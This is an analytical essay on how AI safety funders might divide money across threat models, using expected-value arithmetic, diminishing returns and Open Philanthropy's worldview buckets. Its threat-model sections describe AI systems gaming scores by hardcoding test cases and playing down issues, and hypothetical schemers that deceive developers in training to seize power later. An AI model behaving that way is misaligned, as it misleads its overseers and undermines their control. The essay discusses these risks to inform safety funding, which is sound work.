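# Worldview Diversification and Portfolio Allocation Across AI Threat Models

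## What it means to split effort across threat models

People who fund or do AI safety research disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and so about which work would help prevent one. Suppose a funder has $100 million and takes three competing threat models seriously. In model A, developers train AI systems towards flawed goals, and the systems make errors that are visible but grow as the systems take on more responsibility. In model B, a capable system deliberately deceives its developers until it can act against them. In model C, every system does what its users ask, but people still gradually lose influence over the economy and the state. The funder can spend the whole sum on addressing one threat model or divide it among them, and the theory of portfolio allocation across threat models concerns when dividing it does more good.

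The sum is realistic. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### Three accounts of catastrophe

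A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Threat Models (AI)*, Dougherty and Pfau cite a more demanding definition from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which says a threat model should ideally combine a story about how people come to build artificial general intelligence with a story about how that leads to existential catastrophe. The three sketches above meet only half of Shah's standard, because none of them explains how the systems come to be built.

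A scenario, unlike a threat model, is a supposition about how things stand, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios by that difficulty. The philosopher Adam Bales separates scenario from threat model in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). His scenario assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. His threat model then describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms might aggravate one another until they amount to a catastrophe.

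Model A begins with behaviour that developers already see. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems hardcode test cases (writing in the expected answers without solving the problem), train on the test set and play down issues. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. An influential essay, *What failure looks like*, describes how this could end in a slow catastrophe caused by our growing ability to get what we can measure. Nobody hides the errors in model A, but they do more harm as people hand over work they can no longer check.

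Model B requires a system that understands how its developers train it and has some aim that power would help it achieve. Such a system has a reason to perform well in training, because good performance keeps it in use and earns it trust, so it can pursue its own aim later. *Scheming AIs* (2023) reserves the word "schemers" for systems that play along with training in order to gain power for themselves or other AIs. One argument for taking schemers seriously is that, if playing along is a good route to power, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to do it, whereas the goals that would make a system perform well without scheming are much more specific. A funder would expect a clean test record from both a safe system and a competent schemer, so ordinary testing provides much less evidence about model B than about model A.

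In model C, people can lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly spend what they earn, account for around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gain on shaping policy and opinion, which lets them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough,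 and they call for other work, such as estimating how much influence people have already lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in their account and in a related scenario.

The choice between the models matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A better scoring rule helps if model A is right. It would not help against a schemer, which would learn to satisfy the better rule too, or in model C, where the scoring rule does not cause the problem.

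The choice of three threat models is also one of convenience. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* lists four categories, which are misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimized misalignment". *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* gives one researcher's list from March 2026, which puts misuse (cyberattacks, bioweapons, wars) in its own cluster and groups "getting what you measure" with gradual disempowerment, combining much of A with C. The example here leaves out misuse to keep the arithmetic short. A funder who gives every threat model an equal share spends two thirds of the budget on A and C if they count as two, but half if they count as one, so the number of items on the list can't justify how the money is divided.

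### Why the most probable model need not come first

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Suppose the funder holds the credences below and also estimates how much good a dollar spent on each model would do if that model were right, measured relative to a dollar spent on A.

| Threat model | Credence | Value of work if the model is right | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
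| A: flawed training goals, visible errors | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| B: deliberate deception | 35% | 4 | 1.40 |
| C: gradual loss of influence | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |

These numbers are invented, but one can make a reasonable case for them. If A is right, AI companies would fix many of the visible errors without a donor's help, because such errors annoy customers. If B is right, outside research could make more difference, because companies won't fix faults that nobody has noticed. A permanent loss of influence would be as bad as almost anything, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and money spent without a plan is more likely to be wasted. Someone else could reasonably choose different numbers. For example, if good schemers are so hard to catch that research fails anyway, B deserves much less than a 4.

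A dollar spent on A has a 50% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.50. A dollar spent on B has a 35% chance of doing four units, so its expected value is 1.40, nearly three times as high. The expected value for C is almost as high as for A, even though C has less than a third of A's credence. So a funder who thinks A is the most likely account of what will go wrong should still spend the first dollar on B.

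Only a large change in these estimates would reverse that order. With the credence in C held at 15%, the credence in A would have to rise to 68%, and B's fall to 17%, before a dollar did as much good on A as on B. With the credences unchanged, the value of work on B would have to drop from 4 to about 1.4. People who argue over whether deception is 35% or 25% likely may therefore agree on where to begin. They may also disagree completely despite having the same credences, if only one of them thinks research on deception could work.

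Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the same distinction for choices between whole causes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he points out that the view most worth acting on isn't necessarily the one most likely to be correct. Bales appeals to engineering practice. When NASA plans a mission, it examines failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that any of them will happen. Bales studies his own threat model in the same spirit and doesn't claim it is the most probable one.

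A funder who wants to do as much good as possible on average, and who doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, doesn't yet have a reason to split the money. The figures in the last column are marginal returns, meaning the good that the next dollar does given what is already being spent, and they hold only for the first dollar. If the hundred-millionth dollar did as much good as the first, the funder should give everything to B, even without knowing which model is right. Reading the figures as units of good per million dollars, that would do an expected 140 units, against about 78 for an even three-way split.

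The table also simplifies by assuming that exactly one model is true and that money spent on the other two is lost. Real threat models overlap. *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure involving measurable goals and a sudden one involving systems that try to expand their own influence, without treating them as alternatives. In Bales's model, the harms together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Some research is also useful under more than one model. For example, a method for reading what goes on inside a neural network might expose a schemer or show that a system has learned to chase its score. The simplification is harmless for now because it shows what each input contributes, but working out the size of a sensible split will require dropping it.

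### Splitting by moral worldview, by threat model and by method

A portfolio is the whole set of projects that a person, organisation or field supports, judged together. Calling a portfolio diversified is vague unless one specifies what it is diversified across. There are three common answers, which people often conflate.

A funder can split effort across moral worldviews, threat models or research methods. The split across worldviews settles which causes get money at all. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the giver finds highly plausible. These beliefs can be factual or methodological as well as moral, but the moral ones distinguish this kind of split from the other two. No experiment on an AI system will show how much a hen's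 suffering counts against a person's. When the split is across threat models, everybody may share the same values and disagree about what could go wrong. When it is across research methods, people agree about the danger but don't know which technique will work against it.

Coefficient Giving spreads its grants widely across moral worldviews. It is increasing its grants for global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety in the same year, and in August 2026 it made its largest grant yet to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation reports in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Global health has also received the largest share of what Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have given away so far, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

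That breadth doesn't show how the same organisation divides its AI money. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited applications for roughly $40 million of technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* covered 21 research areas, from attempts to break a model's safeguards to the theory of how training shapes what a model learns. The funder was especially interested in the risk that an AI might develop goals in conflict with those of its developers and users, which is close to model B, with some of A. None of the 21 areas addressed model C by name. The nearest was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, for which Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar. This was one programme among several, so we can't infer the organisation's credences from it. But it shows that a funder can hedge between hen welfare, malaria and AI and then, within a single AI programme,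 mostly support work on one kind of catastrophe.

The British government's Alignment Project funds many approaches to a single problem, how to get AI systems to do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces that 60 projects were chosen from more than 800 applications, with £27 million in total funding. One team is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is applying incentive theory to controlling AI, and two researchers at Stanford want to make it easier to predict which solution a training run will settle on. OpenAI, which is contributing about £5.6 million, gives the usual reason for this breadth in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which is that nobody knows yet which approaches will still work as AI becomes more capable. But funding a variety of methods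 doesn't protect against choosing the wrong threat model. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, all 60 projects could succeed and people could still lose their influence.

Conversely, a funder could use one method across all three threat models. A funder who pays only for measurement could support tests of whether systems trick their human raters, which bear on model A, tests of whether systems can hide dangerous abilities, which bear on B, and estimates of how much influence people have lost over economic decisions, which bear on C.

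How concentrated a bet is also depends on whose portfolio one is judging. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will use AI to speed up mathematical and carefully controlled experimental work on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution, which has no other funder yet, is betting everything on one style of research, while Coefficient Giving holds this grant alongside other large ones, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years.

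How quickly do marginal returns have to fall before some of the $100 million should move from B to A and C? How have Open Philanthropy and Anthropic made such decisions in practice? Should a funder weigh rival views by their probabilities, or treat each view as having its own claim on the money? And how does the answer change when several bets depend on the same assumption, when others already fund the work, or when the person choosing is a researcher with only one career?

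## Diminishing returns as the reason to spread a budget

Investors diversify because they fear variance, meaning a wide spread of possible outcomes. For someone living on savings, the chance of doubling them doesn't make up for an equal chance of losing everything, so it can be reasonable to accept a lower average return for more safety. Karnofsky thinks it would be a mistake to apply this reasoning to the funder with $100 million, because a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing doesn't go bankrupt. He wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral, which means caring only about how much good its grants do on average across all possible outcomes. A risk-neutral funder is indifferent between a certain 100 units of good and an even chance of 200 or nothing.

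If the only possible outcomes are that an AI catastrophe happens or that it doesn't, a funder trying to prevent it should lower its total probability as far as possible. A one-point reduction in that probability is equally valuable whether it comes from one large bet or three small ones. The scale of the catastrophe is therefore not a reason to be cautious about the grants, in the way that the risk of ruin is a reason for an investor to be cautious.

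Karnofsky sees one practical use for lower variance, which is that it helps a funder learn. A funder who puts everything into one long shot and fails can't tell bad judgement from bad luck. Ten independent bets, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, so ten failures are some evidence of bad judgement. He considers this benefit limited, because even a large funder makes few such bets and chooses them all by similar reasoning. The main case for splitting a budget therefore has to be diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on the same work tends to do less good than the one before.

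### Equalising marginal returns

In the three-model example, the first dollar does 1.40 units of good on deliberate deception (B), 0.50 on flawed training goals (A) and 0.45 on gradual loss of influence (C). The funder should start with B, where the marginal return falls as spending grows. Once that return has fallen by 64%, to 0.50, the next dollar does as much good on A as on B, and the funder should start dividing the money between the two. C should get its first dollar when the marginal returns on A and B have both fallen to 0.45.

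To find the whole split, suppose the funder spends a, b and c million dollars on the three models, and let f(x) be how much x million dollars achieves. The funder wants to maximise

0.50 × f(a) + 1.40 × f(b) + 0.45 × f(c), where a + b + c = 100.

Each number in front of an f is a credence times a value. At the best split, every threat model that gets money must have the same marginal return, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from one with a lower return to one with a higher return. If f′ is the slope of f, the condition is 0.50 × f′(a) = 1.40 × f′(b) = 0.45 × f′(c). Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

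The size of the split depends on how quickly f flattens.

| What x million dollars achieves | Effect of ten times the money | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (constant returns) | 10 times as much good | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| √x | 3.2 times as much good | $10.4m | $81.2m | $8.4m |
| log x | the same fixed gain at every tenfold increase | $21.3m | $59.6m | $19.1m |

With square-root returns, the slope is proportional to 1/√x, so spending should be proportional to the squares of the three numbers (0.25, 1.96 and 0.2025). With logarithmic returns, the slope is 1/x, so spending should be proportional to the numbers themselves.

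Under square-root returns, the best split of the budget does 15.5 units of good, only 11% more than the 14.0 units from giving everything to B. An even three-way split does 13.6 units, which is less than giving everything to B.

Both curves are also unrealistic because they are infinitely steep at zero, so every option gets something, however poor it is. Suppose instead that the marginal return on each model starts at the figure above, falls to half that once the model has received some amount k, to a third after 2k, and so on. If k is $10 million, the first $18 million should go to B alone, and the full $100 million splits into about $18 million for A, $67 million for B and $15 million for C. If k is $56 million or more, B should get everything. So two funders with identical credences and values could reasonably choose very different portfolios because they disagree about k.

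### Karnofsky's ten worldviews

Karnofsky made the argument with a rougher calculation. His intuition in 2016 was that, in a cause such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He imagines a budget of ten equal parts and ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good to fund as each of the others. If one part spent on an ordinary worldview does one unit of good, spending all ten parts on the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units. Spending one part on each does 5 + 9 = 14 units, or 1.4 times as much.

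An uneven split does better than the even one, which Karnofsky doesn't claim is the best. If tenfold spending always doubles the good done, then f(x) = x^k, where 10^k = 2, so k is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 0.301. Equalising marginal returns then makes spending proportional to each worldview's value raised to the power 1/(1 − k), which is about 1.43. The best worldview is five times as valuable as each of the others, and five to that power is ten, so it should get ten dollars for every dollar that goes to each of the others. That is 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%, and the total good done is about 15.7 units.

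One can check this without calculus. Ten times the money does twice as much good on this kind of curve, so a worldview that is five times as good and has ten times the money does 5 × 2 = 10 times as much good. The good done per dollar is therefore the same across worldviews. The marginal return on such a curve is about 30% of the average return, so the marginal returns are equal too.

Karnofsky thinks that errors in the estimates strengthen the case for spreading. In a second version of his example, one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units per part and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. An even split then yields at least 1,008 units, while backing the apparent favourite yields 208 on average, so spreading does nearly five times as much good. (His formula for the 208 has an 8 where a zero belongs, though the total is right.)

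However, the errors are a reason to spread the budget only because returns diminish. They make the ten worldviews almost equally good in expectation, since the first part of the budget yields about 104 units if spent on the favourite and 101 if spent on any other. When options are that close and returns fall steeply, an even split is nearly ideal. With the same errors but constant returns, backing the favourite would yield 1,040 units and spreading about 1,011, so the funder should still concentrate.

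Ordinary estimation errors have a similar effect. The option that looks best probably looks that good partly because it was overestimated, so a careful funder moves the estimates partway towards their mean. If the funder in the three-model example moves all three estimates halfway, B's share under square-root returns drops from 81% to 60%.

But some kinds of error don't favour spreading. If the funder has overrated all three models by the same factor, the best split stays the same. Being very unsure about B doesn't change it either, because a risk-neutral funder treats a value of 4 the same as an even chance of 0 or 8. If the estimate for B rests on good evidence while the estimate for C is an optimistic guess, correcting the guess moves money towards B.

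### Where the argument breaks down

Karnofsky's argument requires the options to be reasonably close in value, but they can be far apart. In 2016 he put the cost of saving a year of human life through malaria charity at about $100, and the cost of an equivalent year of hen life, through campaigns against cages, at about one cent. Someone who values the two years equally should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If that person had $100 million to divide, and spending ten times as much on either cause doubled the good done there, the best split would give malaria less than $200. Even in the ten-worldview example, backing only the favourite beats an even split once the favourite is more than nine times as good as the rest.

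The three threat models are much closer than that, with a ratio of about three between the best and the worst, but that ratio depends on invented numbers. A funder who is confident that companies will fix every visible error in time could value outside work on A at close to zero, and would then have no reason to fund it.

The argument also fails if returns are flat. Karnofsky's example is cash transfers to the global poor, where he sees little sign of diminishing returns. Whether returns are flat also depends on the size of the gift. He doesn't recommend diversifying to someone who gives $100,000 a year, because that is too little to change the marginal return in most fields.

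Allocation is harder when a project needs a minimum amount of money to work at all. Under square-root returns, C should get $8.4 million. If research on C achieved nothing with less than $15 million, that $8.4 million would be wasted, and the funder would have to choose between giving C the full $15 million and leaving it out. The full amount is better here, yielding 15.4 units compared with 14.9 for leaving C out. If the minimum were above roughly $31 million, C should get nothing.

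Minimum sizes are common in grantmaking because each new area needs staff before it can use money well. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to adding more people. Coefficient Giving adds that many of its best grants, which were far above its usual bar, became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated an organisation.

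Returns can even rise for a while. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained software engineers for AI safety careers. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. Someone who judged further grants by the first cohort would have badly underestimated their value. But the example comes from a letter in which Coefficient Giving chose it to illustrate its successes, and side projects that stayed small don't appear in such letters.

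### How quickly returns fall in AI safety

Public evidence about the return curve in AI safety comes mostly from funders describing what limits their grantmaking. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like this, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, whose grants are only part of the organisation's AI spending, gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If Karnofsky's rule of thumb applied, more than tripling the money would have done only about 45% more good.

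Coefficient Giving's account of that increase suggests that the curve had shifted. Early in 2025 its staff concluded that more capable AI had made experimental safety research easier, and that the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. If they were right, the extra $111 million paid for work that hadn't been possible when Karnofsky made his estimate. Such a shift also makes the curve hard to infer from past spending, because even if returns diminish at any given moment, grants can stay as good as before while the budget grows.

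Funders have described the shortage in different ways. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which announced the $40 million programme of 2025, offered substantially more money "depending on the quality of applications received", so the organisation expected good proposals to run out before money did. By October 2025, the same organisation, now Coefficient Giving, was calling efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. These statements are compatible if the field as a whole could use more money than one funder can place well. But the organisation was seeking applicants in the first document and other donors in the second, so it had a reason to stress a different shortage in each.

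Muehlhauser (2026) argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that grantmakers were the scarce resource by May 2026. He works at Coefficient Giving and was advertising jobs there. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter objected that five existing organisations could each do some good with another $10 million. Muehlhauser didn't discuss them individually, but he gave general reasons why a good organisation can still have a funding gap. Some want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and some are waiting for its staff to review them. Others could use more money well, but the next dollar would do less good than Coefficient Giving requires of its grants.

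Only the last of these reasons is evidence of diminishing returns to money. Waiting for review suggests that grantmakers have no spare time. If staff hours are the limit, the funder should equalise the good done by the next hour of staff time across threat models, not the good done by the next dollar. Muehlhauser reports that creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. A threat model with few established research groups, as C may be, would then get less money than it would if dollars were the limit, unless the new groups were exceptionally good.

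The supply of researchers is just as hard to assess. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026. Many programmes also take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they see a steep drop in quality beyond the people they accept. AISI faced the same judgement when it chose 60 proposals from a shortlist of 101 for the Alignment Project. The marginal return on a larger budget depends on how good the 61st proposal was, which the counts don't show.

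Funders may soon be able to test this question with much larger sums. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They haven't promised it to AI safety in particular, but 1% of it would exceed the roughly $1 billion that Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving's main donors to spend on AI in 2026.

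### What automated research could change

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, a shortage of researchers will matter less, at least for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, one at a time. The faults included flattering users, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and sent the result for scoring. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

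According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, not counting training runs, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

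When research on a threat model gets cheaper, its share of the budget should rise, stay the same or fall depending on how steeply returns diminish. Suppose automation made a dollar spent on A go ten times as far, without affecting B or C. Under square-root returns, A's share should rise from 10% to 54%. Under logarithmic returns it should stay at 21%, because the cheaper work uses up good opportunities as fast as it saves money. If returns diminished more steeply than that, A should get less than before.

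Chen and colleagues' results hint at how steeply returns diminish. Their agents tended to converge on one approach per fault, and 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't improve the results. Both findings suggest a funder would soon gain little by adding agents to the same problem. But scores kept rising during the runs even as the variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly, so convergence alone doesn't show that returns had run out.

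The cheap research also covers only part of the funder's list. An agent needs a benchmark, a standard test that yields a score, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may not have one. Their ten faults included "deception", but they defined it as a model stating, under pressure, something it knows to be false. A schemer that behaves well on every test, as in model B, would give the agents no score to improve. None of the ten benchmarks covers model C either.

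Some faults may appear only when a system works on its own for days, in which case each trial would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect progress on such faults to be slower and think it may fall behind progress in AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A funder would still be paying people to work out what to measure for those problems, at a rate closer to $150 an hour than $4.

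## How Open Philanthropy divided its money into worldview buckets

Equalising marginal returns only makes sense if a funder can measure every option in the same unit of good. In a January 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into buckets and judge the grants in each bucket by the standards of one worldview, rather than use one unit for all its grants.

The update gives a hypothetical example of what using a single unit can lead to. A funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a person's, and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. On average, a chicken then counts 0.5% as much as a person. If campaigns against cages improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, each dollar does as much good as improving 5 years of human life. The health charities in the example need $500 to improve one year of human life,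 so the campaigns look 2,500 times as cost-effective. If the campaigns can absorb the whole budget at that rate, they should get all of it, even though the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that they achieve nothing of value.

Suppose that a treatment for a rare disease could improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but only 40% as good as the campaigns, so the funder would have to turn it down. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment anyway. Its principle was that a funder who is deeply unsure between two plausible worldviews should accept an ordinary loss by the standards of one to get an extraordinary gain by the standards of the other. It also doubted that the value of grants under such different moral views can be measured in a common unit.

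### From worldviews to budgets

Open Philanthropy built its list of worldviews from two disagreements, one about time and one about animals. A long-termist judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects, while a near-termist might count only the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. On an animal-inclusive view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help have at least 1% of a person's moral weight, while on a human-centred view they have none. Of the four possible combinations, Open Philanthropy treated the two long-termist ones as almost the same because they lead to similar grants. That left long-termist, near-termist animal-inclusive and near-termist human-centred worldviews.

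Each worldview gets a bucket of money, and the harder problem is deciding how big each bucket should be. Open Philanthropy called equal shares a "blunt and unprincipled" approach and used them only as a starting point. It wanted to give more to worldviews that its staff found more credible, and suggested measuring credibility by the probability that staff would endorse a worldview after long reflection. It also wanted to give more to worldviews with more at stake. Suppose the staff have 80% credence in worldview X and 20% in worldview Y, but Y's opportunities, if Y is correct, are 1,000 times as good. Dividing the money by credence gives Y 20%. Multiplying credence by value makes a dollar spent on Y 250 times as good as one spent on X, so Y gets nearly everything. Open Philanthropy expected to choose a split somewhere between these two. It also considered adjusting the shares as if the worldviews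 had bargained with one another.

Once a bucket has money, staff compare each possible grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket. A malaria grant competes with other ways of helping people in the near term, not with AI safety grants. Staff use the same comparison to decide when to spend. If they expect to find better long-termist grants in later years, they can save the long-termist money while spending the near-termist money quickly.

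Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down their preferred allocations, and perhaps enter their credences in a shared spreadsheet. Someone would then summarise the main disagreements. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the funders behind Good Ventures, would make the final decision and revise the shares repeatedly as giving grew towards a peak that might be ten or more years away. For 2019, Open Philanthropy also planned a "worldview investigations" function to examine the debatable beliefs behind its priorities, according to *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

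The 2018 update included some figures, which Open Philanthropy presented as likely recommendations that could still change.

| Purpose of the money | Likely recommendation in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Long-termist giving | at least 50% of available capital |
| "Straightforward charity" | about 10% of available capital |
| Policy | at least $50 million a year for about five years |
| Scientific research | at least $50 million a year for about five years |
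| Near-termist, animal-inclusive giving | substantial, with no figure |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. A grant for pandemic research, for example, could serve both the long-termist and the scientific goals. The 10% for straightforward charity was a minimum, so Open Philanthropy wouldn't add anything if the other buckets already gave that much.

Straightforward charity meant helping people in ways that don't depend on exotic or speculative claims. In practice, Open Philanthropy followed the recommendations of GiveWell, a non-profit that researches charities. Half of the 10% was a yearly minimum, equal to 5% of that year's giving, and GiveWell could spread the other half over time as it thought best. After some adjustments, this came to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

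### Practical reasons for the buckets

Open Philanthropy set its policy and science budgets to become good at those kinds of grantmaking, with little regard to how plausible any worldview was. It expected the skills to help with whichever causes it later favoured. It estimated that a science programme needed around $50 million a year, across a range of topics, to attract the best advisers. In some policy areas, it thought a funder might need to spend about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees.

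Open Philanthropy also diversified to get feedback. Many long-termist grants have effects that nobody can observe, or that matter only if an unlikely disaster occurs. An organisation that made only such grants would struggle to tell whether its judgement was good. Work on farm animals and criminal justice could show results within a few years, which was partly why Open Philanthropy was inclined to keep funding criminal justice reform. A similar argument could apply within an AI programme, where progress on model A is much easier to observe than on model B.

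Open Philanthropy also wanted to influence how other philanthropists choose causes. It thought it would have much less influence if it funded only animal welfare, because it would have little practical advice for donors interested in other causes.

The money for straightforward charity was partly meant to earn trust. The update's author thought they would instinctively distrust an organisation that gave nothing to plainly good causes if they knew less about AI risk. The other board members generally didn't accept that argument, but they shared the intuition that the allocation mattered. The author expected them to agree that, without it, they would worry more about deceiving themselves because the other work had become so ambitious.

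These are good reasons to be active in several causes, but they don't determine how much each should get. The update describes less than 1% for straightforward charity as clearly too little and more than 50% as clearly too much, which leaves a wide range around the chosen 10%.

### The buckets in 2026

Coefficient Giving still practises worldview diversification. Its website's current explainer, which draws on Karnofsky's 2016 essay, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Science had its own budget in 2018 for practical reasons, but it now counts as a worldview. The worldview that covers AI now focuses on preventing catastrophes, a goal people can support without caring mainly about distant generations.

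Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. It now divides its work among 14 funds.

Coefficient Giving's recent support for GiveWell shows how a bucket's own bar works. In December, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) said that GiveWell was expected to receive a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 giving, and linked the grant to the "straightforward charity" bucket of 2018. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a larger sum. Coefficient Giving expected much more philanthropic money to arrive, so it wanted to fund good opportunities while they were still cheap and help grantees prepare to grow.

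To spend more, Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. By its own conversion, 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's bar stood at 6x. An extra dollar therefore did more good at GiveWell's margin than at Coefficient Giving's, and moving some money to GiveWell would help to close the gap. This applies the equalising of marginal returns described earlier within one bucket. The announcement didn't apply the comparison to AI grants, and lowering the bar for health didn't require lowering the bar for AI.

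Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether the old idea of straightforward charity still matters here. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees modest extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thinks comparing the funding bars already accounts for that value.

The shares can also change faster than the 2018 update suggested. Open Philanthropy had planned to make large budget changes gradually, especially cuts, but the GiveWell allocation for 2026 rose almost sixfold within a year of being set. In July, Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. In November, Reid announced further funding that brought the 2026–2028 total to $4.5 billion (*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). Coefficient Giving also hopes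 that other donors will join in, so that global health depends less on any single funder, including itself (*We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026).

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to publish how it currently divides its money among the four worldviews. Neither its explainer nor its recent announcements give the shares. According to a reply in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a forum thread, the organisation published yearly overviews under its old name but now lists only selected grants on its fund pages. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that some AI safety grants aren't public.

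Outsiders can use the public totals to set rough limits on how the money is divided. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety work and $65 million to biosecurity, together about 40% of $1 billion. It also funds AI policy, which isn't listed in these figures, so it's unclear whether catastrophic risks received half of the money. For 2026, the expected AI commitments of over $1 billion, the $1 billion for GiveWell and at least $150 million for biosecurity put GiveWell's share below 47%. That share would fall to 10% only if total commitments reached $10 billion.

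Forbes India reports that global health has received the most money so far, but this is also a weak test of the 2018 plan. The 50% for long-termist giving was a share of all available capital, including money the funders had not yet spent.

### How the AI money is spread

The buckets separate causes, not AI threat models. Flawed training goals (A), deliberate deception (B) and gradual loss of influence (C) are all ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, so work on all three belongs in the same bucket. A funder could follow the 2018 system exactly, give half its capital to long-termist causes and spend all of its AI money on deliberate deception. People who cite worldview diversification as a reason to fund several AI threat models are therefore applying to threat models an argument that Open Philanthropy made about causes.

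Coefficient Giving does diversify its AI grants, but for other reasons. In the 2025 letter, Berger writes that the organisation has no single theory of change for making AI go well. He says it spreads its bets and supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures".

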